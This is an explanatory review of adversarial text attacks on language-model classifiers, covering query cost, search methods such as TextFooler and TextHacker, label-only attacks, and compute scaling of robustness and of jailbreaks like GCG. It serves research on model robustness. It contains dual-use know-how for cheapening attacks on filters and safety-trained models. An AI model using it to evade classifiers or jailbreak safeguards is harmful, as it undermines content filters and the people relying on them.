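# Adversarial text attacks on transformer language models: the cost of search and the choice of which texts to attack

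## Text attacks and how their cost is counted

An adversarial text attack changes a few words or characters in a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, while a person still reads the same meaning. Researchers run such attacks to find out how easily a model breaks, and other people use them to get a text past an automated filter. Most attacks work by trial and error. The attacker alters the text, sends it to the model under attack, called the target model, looks at the answer and tries again. Each call to the model is a query, and a successful change usually takes tens to thousands of queries.

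### What the target model takes in and returns

The usual target is a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current ones are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers still attack in 2026, uses 768 numbers per token and passes them through twelve layers, each of which updates every token's numbers using those of the other tokens. Many classifiers of this type put a special marker token at the front of the text and use its final numbers as a summary of the whole. A last small layer turns the summary into one raw score z per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

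p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label with the highest probability is the model's answer. The full output for a review might be "positive 0.91, negative 0.09".

A large language model only continues text and has no such labels built in, so to use one as a classifier, you prompt it for a label. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prompted two fairly small models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, to answer only 0 if a sentence was negative or 1 if it was positive. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to output a single digit. On short film reviews, the untuned version was right 79.7% of the time and the tuned version 97.0%. They excluded texts from the evaluation when a model refused to answer.

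### What counts as an adversarial example

Here is an invented film review, before and after an attacker swaps one word for a synonym:

> The film starts slowly, but the ending is gripping and the cast is superb.

> The film starts slowly, but the ending is absorbing and the cast is superb.

Suppose the classifier gives the first version a 0.91 probability of being positive and the second only 0.38. Its answer changes from positive to negative, although no reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper describing a widely used attack toolkit, gives a real example. A classifier built from BERT scores "Perfect performance by the actor" as 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" as 100% negative.

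The formal definition is short. Write F(x) for the label that the model gives to a text x, and x̃ for the altered text. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, call x̃ an adversarial example if

F(x̃) ≠ F(x),  x̃ ∈ A,  and  G(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

F(x̃) ≠ F(x) means the answer has changed. A is the set of altered texts that the attack's editing rules permit, G measures how far the altered text is from the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

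Attacks are subject to two kinds of constraint. Editing rules limit the changes an attacker may try, for example by allowing only synonyms with the same part of speech and protecting words like "the" and "when". Distance limits apply to the finished text. Distance is commonly measured with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a vector of length one. If h and h̃ are the two vectors, the distance is G = 1 − h·h̃, which is zero when the vectors coincide and grows as they point in different directions. A cruder measure is the share of words changed, which in the invented review is one in fourteen, or about 7%. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, include both measures in their definition, capping the share of words changed and setting a minimum similarity, and also limit the number of queries. The attacker can check all the constraints on their own computer, so a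 candidate that breaks one can be rejected without using a query.

These constraints are a rough substitute for human judgement. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of reviews that five attack methods had altered, with 50 reviews per method. On short film reviews, the volunteers gave the original label to only 63 to 70% of the altered texts. On long reviews, the figure was 64% for the weakest method and 87 to 91% for the others. Some of the shortfall must be ordinary disagreement, since short reviews can be hard to label. But GPT-4o, which labelled 91.5% of the untouched short reviews correctly, got only 61 to 66% of the altered ones right, so a fair number of the attacks counted as successful probably did change the meaning. Loosening an attack's constraints can make it appear to need fewer queries, so query counts from two papers are comparable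 only if the constraints match.

### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send queries and collect the results. A white-box attacker can compute gradients, which show directly how changing each token would affect the output.

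The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the black-box target returns. Score-based access gives the attacker the model's probabilities, while label-only access gives only the final answer. In the invented review from earlier, swapping "superb" for "excellent" might lower the positive probability from 0.91 to 0.62. An attacker who sees the scores learns that this swap is worth building on, but one who sees only the label still gets "positive" and learns almost nothing. Guo and colleagues point out that most commercial services return no scores, which is why so much recent work concentrates on the label-only case.

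Names for these types of access vary between papers. Many authors write "soft-label" for score-based access and "hard-label" for label-only access. Some call score-based access "grey-box", a term NIST reserves for attackers with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts, among those that the model classified correctly to begin with, on which the attack succeeds. Texts that the model already gets wrong do not count, since there is nothing to flip. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, compute it from accuracies:

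attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

In one of their tests BERT's accuracy on long film reviews fell from 97.9% to 54.4%, a success rate of 44%.

A very high attack success rate may cover only a small share of the texts, so its denominator is worth checking. Liang and colleagues report a rate of 93.5% against the untuned Qwen2.5 on sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, but the model sorted only 23.7% of them correctly before the attack. If the rate is counted over correct answers, it describes less than a quarter of the questions, and probably ones the model classified with low confidence. Morris and colleagues raised a related problem in 2020, that researchers often tested their attacks on different texts and models, which made the results hard to compare.

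A query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed, either for each text or for a whole pool of texts. Guo and colleagues set a budget for each text, from 50 queries for the shortest reviews to 1,000 for the longest. They count every query, including those used to find an initial rough adversarial example to improve on. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries per text in their main comparison.

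To judge whether queries were well spent, one needs a figure that joins successes to costs:

successes per query = successful attacks / all queries spent

"All" has to include the queries spent on texts where the attack failed, and any queries spent on deciding which texts to attack. Many papers instead report the average number of queries over successful attacks only, which can mislead badly. Take two invented methods, each with ten texts and a budget of 200 queries per text, where every failure uses up the full budget:

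| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 5 | 2 |
| Queries on successful attacks | 5 × 100 = 500 | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| Queries on failed attacks | 5 × 200 = 1,000 | 8 × 200 = 1,600 |
| Average over successful attacks only | 100 | 40 |
| All queries per success | 300 | 840 |

Method B needs nearly three times as much search per adversarial example as method A when failed attacks are counted. Averaged over successful attacks only, it appears to need 40% as much, because it succeeds only on texts that take little search and the average leaves out the search spent on its failures.

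The effect is milder with real text data. Ghosh and Rusert report average query counts both for successful attacks alone and for all attacks, which makes it possible to calculate the queries needed per success. They compare the standard way of finding the words that matter to the classifier, which tests every word in turn, with their own method, which repeatedly halves the text. Against BERT on long film reviews, successful attacks average 269 queries with the standard method and 110 with halving, a saving of 59%. Over all attacks the averages are 317 and 173, but halving succeeds on only 28% of texts, compared with 44% for the standard method. Dividing the average over all attacks by the success rate gives about 713 queries per success for the standard method and 607 for halving, a smaller but still useful saving of 15%. On short news items, halving uses slightly fewer queries when only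 successes are counted (84 against 89), but slightly more per success when failures are included (about 359 against 336).

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on attacking image models, also averages query counts over successful attacks only in its main results. A supplement recalculates the averages with every failed attack counted at the cap of 10,000 queries. This is a reasonable repair, though it overstates the number of queries used by any attack that gives up early.

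### Two things called "selection"

Papers on text attacks use "selection" for two different decisions. Ghosh and Rusert mean word selection, the choice of which word to change in a text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, also uses the term this way, describing a "selection mechanism" that ranks words by how much the prediction changes when each one is deleted. Raina and Gales mean input selection, which is finding the texts in a pool whose predictions an attack could flip with the smallest change.

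The two decisions act on different parts of the cost. Let q be the average number of queries per attacked text, r the attack success rate, and s the number of queries spent on choosing texts, divided by the number of texts attacked. Then

queries per success = (q + s) / r.

For method A in the table, q is 150, s is zero and r is 0.5, which gives 300 again. Better word selection lowers q. Input selection is meant to raise r, and may also lower q if attacks on the chosen texts succeed sooner, but it can raise s above zero. If an attacker picks 100 texts from a pool of 10,000 and uses one query to score each candidate, s is 100, which in this example would cancel most of the gain even if every attack succeeded. If the attacker can score the pool without querying the target model, s stays at zero, though the scoring still takes computation.

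Most text studies do not deliberately select which texts to attack. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts at random, and Guo and colleagues drew 500. Liang and colleagues, however, kept only sentences of more than ten tokens from one set of film reviews, because their limit on altered words left no room for a change in some of the very short ones. This was sensible, but it means that their success rate on that set applies only to longer sentences.

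### Who pays

For academic researchers, the cost is mostly time on graphics processors (GPUs). Ghosh and Rusert wrote their paper with poorly equipped groups in mind. They ran most of their attacks on the online GPU services Google Colab and Kaggle, where each combination they tested took roughly 40 minutes.

A developer who audits their own model also needs computing time, but can inspect the model's internals and doesn't have to avoid detection. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

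Guo and colleagues note that an outside attacker also has to pay for queries and may be given away by sending many near-identical texts. *AdvQDet* (2024), a defence for image models, lists what a provider could do on detecting such queries: reject the query, limit how often the user can send more, ban the account, or quietly return the stored answer to the earlier, similar query. Returning the stored answer is the worst for the attacker, who uses up a query and gets no new information. None of these responses depends on the input being an image, but how reliably a provider could spot near-duplicates in text is a separate question.

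There are three broad views on whether and how to make these attacks more efficient. One is that the search within each text is wasteful, so researchers should improve how it finds a word and its replacement. Another is that attacking resistant texts is wasteful, so researchers should start with the texts where an attack is most likely to succeed. The third is that researchers should keep to a random sample and accept the inefficiency, because a success rate from hand-picked texts doesn't measure how the model does on ordinary ones.

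## Why searching for a successful change takes many queries

An attacker can change the words of a text in any combination, so the number of possible altered texts multiplies with every word. Suppose a text has W words and the attacker has M substitutes for each. Every word then has M + 1 options, since it can also stay as it is, and the text as a whole has (M + 1)^W versions. One of these is the original, which leaves

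(M + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. For a sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each, this gives 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 116,000 years. A rule that at most three words may change cuts the number to 147,350, which is still a lot of queries for one sentence.

An attacker who sees the model's scores can search a 20-word sentence, with five possible substitutes for each word, in about 120 queries. One query gives the score of the original, and another 20 show how the score changes when the attacker deletes each word in turn. The attacker then starts with the word whose deletion changed the score most, tests its five substitutes, keeps the one that lowers the score furthest, and moves on to the next word. Going through the whole sentence this way adds only 20 × 5 = 100 queries. This kind of search is called greedy because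 it takes the best available step each time and never goes back.

However, a greedy search can miss combinations of replacements that would work. Take another invented review, "The plot is thin, but the songs are lovely and the dancing is joyful", which a classifier scores as 0.90 positive. Replacing "lovely" with "pretty" lowers the score to 0.70 and replacing it with "sweet" lowers it to 0.75, so the search keeps "pretty". Replacing "joyful" with "merry" then lowers the score to 0.55, and if no other word helps, the attack fails. "Sweet" and "merry" together would have lowered the score to 0.45 and changed the answer, but the search never tries them together because it has already fixed "pretty" when it reaches "joyful". Guo and colleagues' main objection to greedy attacks is that every word the search fixes reduces the set of combinations it can still reach.

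### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is a greedy attack of this kind, and researchers still use it as a yardstick in 2026. It needs score-based access. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the attack runs as follows:

1. Query the original text, then delete each word in turn and query again. A word's importance is the drop in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion alone changes the answer, the rise in the new label's probability counts as well.
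2. Remove common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. This happens after step 1, so the queries spent on deleting them are wasted.
3. For the most important word left, list up to 50 substitutes. These are its nearest neighbours among word vectors built to place synonyms close together, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard substitutes with a different part of speech, and those that move the whole text too far from its original meaning according to a sentence encoder.
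5. Query the target model with each remaining substitute. If any of them change the answer, use the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, provided that any does, and return to step 3 with the next word.

The attack fails when it runs out of words. On film reviews averaging 215 words, Jin and colleagues report an average of 1,134 queries against BERT, which divides up roughly like this:

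| Step | Average queries | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| Query the original | 1 | 1 |
| Delete each word | 215 | 215 |
| List and filter substitutes | 0 | 0 |
| Query the substitutes | 918 | 10,750 |
| Total | 1,134 | 10,966 |

The upper limit assumes 50 usable substitutes for each of the 215 words, but the actual number is always lower because the attack skips common words and the filters remove many candidates. Even at 50 candidates per word, 918 queries are enough to cover at least 18 words, yet the attack changes only about 13 on average (6.1% of the text). TextFooler therefore spends some of its queries on words for which it tests every candidate and finds none that helps.

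The number of queries grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler averages 166 queries on 20-word reviews, 357 on 43-word news items and 4,403 on 885-word news articles, or about five to eight queries per word. Guo and colleagues ran the attack on the same sets of reviews and got lower averages, 110 queries for the short reviews and 733 for the long ones. Differences in the trained models or the settings probably explain the gap, so these counts are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

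To test the ranking in step 1, Jin and colleagues tried changing the same share of words picked at random. BERT's accuracy on short reviews then fell from 86.0% to only 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison in which a random-order search continued until it succeeded or ran out of words. On Yelp reviews (of restaurants and other businesses), with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts, against 54.3% with deletion ranking, and its successful attacks took about half as many queries (118 against 238). With a different source of substitutes, random order succeeded on only 72%, against 92% with the ranking. Much of the ranking's benefit is probably that it reduces the number of changed words, which matters most when the attacker has to stay under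 a strict limit.

### Wider searches

Before 2020, papers that introduced a new search algorithm often also changed the permitted substitutes or constraints, so a higher success rate might have come only from looser rules. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by running every search under the same rules. They attacked BERT and an older type of neural network, and compared greedy search with ranking to four alternatives that try more combinations.

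Full greedy search skips the ranking and tests every substitute for every word. It makes the single best change, then tests all the remaining words again. Beam search does the same but keeps the best few altered texts after each round instead of only one, so a change that looks second-best at first can still turn out best later. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, here 60. In each of up to 20 rounds, it mixes pairs of them, favouring those that have lowered the score most, and changes one more word in each. Particle-swarm search also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but it mixes each text with its own best earlier version and with the best version found across all 60. It generates every possible substitution in the text before choosing each new change.

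The second column of the table shows the most queries each search could need for the sentence of 20 words with five substitutes per word. The first three figures are direct counts that assume each word changes at most once, and the last two come from Yoo and colleagues' formulas. The other columns show their results for BERT with WordNet synonyms. The query averages cover only successful attacks, so including the queries spent on failed attacks would raise the number per success in every row.

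| Search | Most queries, 20-word sentence | Short film reviews: success, queries | Yelp reviews: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking | 120 | 54.0%, 40 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Full greedy | 1,050 | 59.4%, 69 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam, keeping 8 texts | 7,700 | 65.8%, 303 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic | 6,000 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 120,000 | 65.4%, 2,078 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

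Greedy search with ranking misses some successful attacks, but far fewer than the size of the search space might suggest. On Yelp reviews, beam search has a success rate 13 percentage points higher than greedy search but uses about 41 times as many queries per successful attack. Particle-swarm search has a success rate 21 points higher but uses about 122 times as many. The genetic algorithm is hard to justify, because it used more queries than the widest beam search in 11 of 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one.

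Length explains much of the difference between the two sets of reviews. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries that greedy search with ranking needs, but roughly quadruples the number for full greedy and beam search, which go over the whole text again after each change. On very short texts, the ranked version can need more queries than full greedy search. For a task with sentences of around eight words, full greedy search averaged 19 queries per successful attack and the ranked version 30, because ranking so few words took more queries than it saved.

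Extra queries can also make the changes smaller. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on long film reviews. Their ordinary greedy search averaged 425 queries per successful attack and changed 7% of the words. PWWS, an older method that tests every word's substitutes just to rank the words, averaged 1,498 queries and changed 5%. CLARE, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them, needed 29,460 queries and changed 1%. Nearly every attack succeeded with all three methods, so the extra queries here served almost entirely to reduce how much of the text changed.

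### When the model returns only a label

All of these searches depend on scores. With label-only access, most queries return the answer that the attacker already had, and information theory gives a way to measure how little they reveal. If a query changes the answer with probability p, its result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. If one altered text in fifty changes the answer, that comes to 0.14 bits per query. Ranking the words by deletion is hopeless too, since removing one word from a long review hardly ever changes the label.

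Most label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting from a text that already gets a wrong answer. They replace words at random until the answer changes, which usually leaves the text badly mangled, and then try to undo as much of the damage as they can while keeping the answer wrong. The attacker learns much more from each query in the second stage, because a small repair often restores the correct answer. When Guo and colleagues ran LBA, their own label-only attack, against BERT on short reviews, 29% of the altered texts they sent after the initial stage got a wrong answer, which corresponds to about 0.87 bits per query.

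*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses these answers to build a substitute for the missing word ranking. It allows four synonyms per word and keeps a table with a weight for every word and every synonym, all starting at zero. Once it has a first adversarial example, it repeatedly picks up to five changed words, preferring those with low importance in the table, and swaps each for the original word or another synonym. If the model's answer is still wrong, TextHacker keeps the new text, raises the weights of the words it put in and lowers those of the words it took out by twice as much. If the answer is correct, it discards the new text and adjusts the weights the other way. It does this for a population of four texts and sometimes mixes two of them, to avoid getting stuck.

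Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final text differs from the original in fewer than 25% of its words, so after an attack first changes the model's label, it needs more queries to reduce the number of changed words. With a limit of 2,000 queries for each long film review, TextHacker succeeded against BERT on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Two earlier label-only attacks succeeded on 77.0% and 78.8%. The genetic and particle-swarm attacks, which also saw the model's scores, succeeded on only 50.9% and 60.3%. At limits up to 2,000 queries, the three label-only attacks succeeded far more often than the two score-based ones. At higher limits, the score-based attacks improved quickly but never caught up with TextHacker, whose success rate stayed fairly steady.

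Scores are still useful despite this. Genetic and particle-swarm searches do poorly on a small query budget because a large population uses up the queries before it has had time to improve. When Yu and colleagues cut the population from 30 texts to four, the genetic attack's success rate on reviews rose from 35.5% to 88.2%, though the share of words it changed also rose, from 3.4% to 9.4%.

TextFooler is a better comparison, and Guo and colleagues tested it alongside several label-only attacks on long film reviews. With 400 queries per review, the label-only attacks changed BERT's answer on 87% of reviews and TextFooler on only 40%. But the four older label-only methods altered 14 to 23% of the words, against 3% for TextFooler. With 1,000 queries, they still altered 9 to 19%, against 5%. These methods need the extra queries to undo unnecessary word changes left by a crude first success. LBA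 had much less to undo and was down to 4.2% of the words within 400 queries, so a better search can make up for much of the missing score information. However, the success rates were obtained under different rules. TextFooler rejects any substitute below a minimum similarity, while the label-only attacks try to keep the similarity high without a fixed minimum.

Yu and colleagues also tried TextHacker on Amazon's commercial sentiment analysis service, with the same budget of 2,000 queries. It succeeded on 75% of reviews and took 5.7 minutes per review. They used only 20 reviews because of the service's price, so the success rate is rough.

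### Failed attacks and constraint checks

A successful attack can stop early, but a failed one usually continues until it has used up its candidates or its budget. Longer lists of candidates therefore tend to add more queries when attacks fail more often. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), an entry in a competition on fooling misinformation detectors, used BERT-Attack, a greedy attack in which a copy of BERT suggests substitutes for each word, and doubled the number of substitutes per word from 36 to 72. On a set of politically slanted news articles, the attack already succeeded against BERT 96% of the time, and doubling the substitutes raised the average from 615 to 723 queries (18%). Against RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained on much more text, a third of the attacks had failed, and the average rose from 1,744 to 2,689 queries (54%).

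Belde and colleagues report the average number of queries for all attacks and for successful ones, so one can estimate the average for failed attacks. When their greedy search could change any number of words, successful attacks averaged 425 queries and failed ones roughly 1,000, though only about 1% failed. With a limit of 15 changed words, 44% failed, averaging about 315 queries, compared with 250 for successful attacks. These totals include around 215 queries that every attack uses to rank the words first. Excluding the ranking, a failed attack with this limit used about three times as many queries as a successful one.

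The models that check constraints use time and memory that query counts don't measure. TextFooler runs a sentence encoder on its candidates, and *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) found that this encoder can take up to 9 gigabytes of GPU memory. In the paper's test, attacking 1,000 long film reviews with TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or nearly five hours. Replacing the deletion ranking with one based on gradients, which requires white-box access, cut this to 8,760 seconds. Yoo and Qi's own attack, which also uses a lighter similarity model, took 5,988 seconds. Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with two other label-only attacks on Amazon's service. Those two check similarity with a sentence encoder as they search, and they took 8.7 and 9.3 minutes per review, compared with 5.7 for TextHacker.

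Constraints also increase the number of queries, even though checking them uses none, because they rule out some substitutes that would have worked. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, the average number of queries per long film review fell from 1,134 to 884. The average similarity between the altered texts and the originals also fell, from 0.86 to 0.82.

### How unevenly the cost falls

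The number of queries needed varies widely around these averages from text to text. In Guo and colleagues' tests on long film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 40% with a budget of 400 queries per text, 66% with 700 and 75% with 1,000. At these rates, 34 of 100 reviews still have their correct label after 700 queries each. Another 300 queries per review changes the label of nine of these, while the remaining 25 use up to 7,500 more queries in total without a label change.

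Length, which an attacker can see without sending a query, explains only some of this unevenness. When Lewoniewski and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa using the same slanted news articles, the average number of queries nearly tripled between BERT and RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues also found that TextFooler could easily make a detector label a real news article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder. An attacker who knew this could save queries by choosing real articles.

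The data from Belde and colleagues let us estimate how much an attacker would gain by knowing in advance which texts will resist attack. The table below covers their greedy search on long film reviews, with different limits on the number of changed words. The fourth column is the average number of queries over all attacks, divided by the success rate. The last column is the average over successful attacks only, which is how many queries each success would take if the attacker could skip all the failures without using any queries to identify them.

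| Words the attack may change | Success rate | Average queries, all attacks | Queries per success | Queries per success, failures skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 238 | about 1,290 | 215 |
| 5 | 27% | 247 | about 930 | 216 |
| 15 | 56% | 279 | about 500 | 250 |
| No limit | 99% | 433 | about 440 | 425 |

With a limit of three words, five out of every six queries are used on texts that never flip, so an attacker who knew in advance which texts would flip would need only a sixth as many queries per success. With a limit of 15 words, the same knowledge would halve the number of queries. With no limit, almost every attack succeeds, and skipping the failures would save only about 3%. Choosing which texts to attack can therefore help most when the constraints are strict or the model is hard to fool. An attacker could in principle do better than the last column by also picking the texts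 that flip after the fewest queries, but real predictions would be imperfect and might themselves require queries.

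## What attacks cost on small and large models

A query to a large model takes far more computing than the same query to a small one, so two attacks with equal query counts can differ enormously in cost. Researchers usually measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Unlike running time, a FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware. For a transformer with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) that processes L tokens, one pass through the model takes about

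FLOPs per query ≈ 2 × N × L.

The factor is 2 because each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. If the model writes an answer, L also includes the answer's tokens. Computing gradients takes about another 4 × N × L operations, so a pass with gradients takes about three times as much computation as one without.

The calculation assumes a film review of 280 tokens, or about 215 words, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The query counts in the table come from a single 2025 comparison, in which Belde and colleagues ran the same greedy search against DistilBERT and Llama 3 and succeeded on nearly every review with both.

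| | DistilBERT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 66 million | 8 billion |
| FLOPs per query | 37 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| Queries per successful attack | 425 | 430 |
| FLOPs per successful attack | 16 trillion | 1,930 trillion |

The attacks on DistilBERT and Llama 3 use almost the same number of queries, but the attack on Llama 3 takes about 120 times as much computation. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because about a third of DistilBERT's parameters are in a table of token vectors that the model only looks up.

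Saving one query to Llama 3 saves as much computing as saving 120 queries to DistilBERT. An attacker can also choose which texts to attack without querying Llama 3. Scoring a candidate text with a surrogate model the size of DistilBERT uses less than 1% of the computing of one Llama 3 query.

### Robustness as models grow

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models that varied more than a thousandfold in size. They turned ten models from Pythia, an open research family, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The Pythia classifiers were trained for six tasks: detecting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the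 longer of two words. For Qwen2.5, they used the first four tasks and also tested whether the chat versions refuse harmful requests.

All three attacks in the study leave the original text unchanged and add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and draws new ones until the model's answer changes or the budget runs out. GCG, a white-box attack, also adds ten tokens, but in each round it uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. These results come from attacks on text, but the altered texts don't look like normal emails or reviews, so the results may not carry over to synonym attacks.

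Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, ten rounds of GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's answer almost every time and the largest model's answer less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word length size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. Robustness improved steadily with size only on refusing harmful requests, and the chat models tested on that task had already gone through safety training.

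More attack computing, by contrast, raised the success rate smoothly across models, sizes and attacks. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computing used, and a and b are fitted numbers. The odds of success, ρ / (1 − ρ), are therefore proportional to κ^a. If a were 0.5, four times the computing would double the odds, which would raise a success rate of 10% to 18%, or one of 90% to 95%. Under this formula, the success rate rises gradually with computing, without a sudden jump at some threshold, so a test that stops at a fixed amount of computing is weak evidence of what an attacker with more could do.

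To compare models of different sizes, the study divides attack computing by the computing that went into the model's original training. This is less exotic than it sounds. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where D is the number of training tokens, so a single pass costs a share of

2NL / 6ND = L / 3D.

The parameter count N cancels out when an attack's compute is divided by the model's pretraining compute. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a pass over 280 tokens takes the same share of pretraining compute, about 3 in 10 billion, whatever the model's size. A larger share therefore means that the attacker needed more passes. Attacks on larger models usually took a larger share, though not for every combination of task and attack. Larger Pythia models consistently took more rounds to attack, while the Qwen2.5 models took similar numbers at every size. Howe and colleagues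 suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, narrows the differences between sizes.

### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacked texts with their correct labels. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach the same robustness, because each round took more compute. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

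Training against GCG also helped against BEAST at every model size, but the protection depended on where the attacker put the attack string. When the string moved from the end to a point 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues plotted the computing an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one text against the computing already used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training forces the attacker to double their computing too. The slopes were below 1 for every model size tested, so by this measure the attacker has the advantage. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender would have to quadruple the training to double the computing an attacker needs. The slopes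 are even worse for the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training.

The lines for larger models do lie further in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from Pythia models of up to about 12 billion parameters. It also leaves out that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every text, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that the attacker uses less compute in total.

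### Plotting success against computing

Two 2026 studies compare different attacks by the compute they use, measured in FLOPs. Both study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chat model to answer a harmful request that it should refuse. The results are only indirect evidence about attacks on classifiers, because the attacker isn't trying to preserve a text's meaning and another model has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

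*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with three attacks. One is GCG, one has a second model rewrite the request, and one uses fixed templates. The paper's risk-compute curves plot an attack's cumulative success rate against the average FLOPs used per request, including requests on which the attack failed. The attacker gets up to ten steps per request, which the study calls queries. But each GCG step runs 128 candidates through the target, so ten steps take well over a thousand calls, compared with ten for the templates.

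The table shows how many trillion FLOPs per request each attack used before it succeeded on half of 200 requests. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training.

| Target model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion: base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| after training on preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
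| after reinforcement learning (final) | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

All three attacks succeeded on every request against the Tulu 3 base model within ten steps, but GCG used more than six times as much computation as the templates to get halfway to that result. The Tulu 3 rows also show the effect of training at a constant size. The version trained only on example answers was the hardest to attack, and the two later training stages made the model easier to attack again.

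Safety training can reduce the compute that one kind of attack needs while increasing it for others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training raised the compute needed to reach half the requests from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion FLOPs with rewriting, and from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion with templates. GCG never reached half on the ordinary version, but it did on the safety-trained one, using 189 trillion FLOPs. This is probably because the training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that GCG finds.

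Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

score(B) = a + b(1 − e^(−cB))

B is attack computing in trillions of FLOPs, a is the starting score, a + b is the ceiling, and c sets how fast the curve approaches it. The paper calls the score an attack success rate, but it is really an average grade from 1 to 10 that GPT-5 gave the answers, so a score of 9 doesn't mean that 90% of attacks succeeded. An attack achieves half of its possible gain at B = ln 2 / c. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the fitted values are:

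| Attack | Starting score | Ceiling | Trillion FLOPs for half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3.19 | 5.16 | 3,221 |
| Repeated sampling | 3.79 | 8.83 | 1,322 |
| Rewriting | 9.11 | 9.80 | 1,391 |
| Genetic search | 7.17 | 8.92 | 2,848 |

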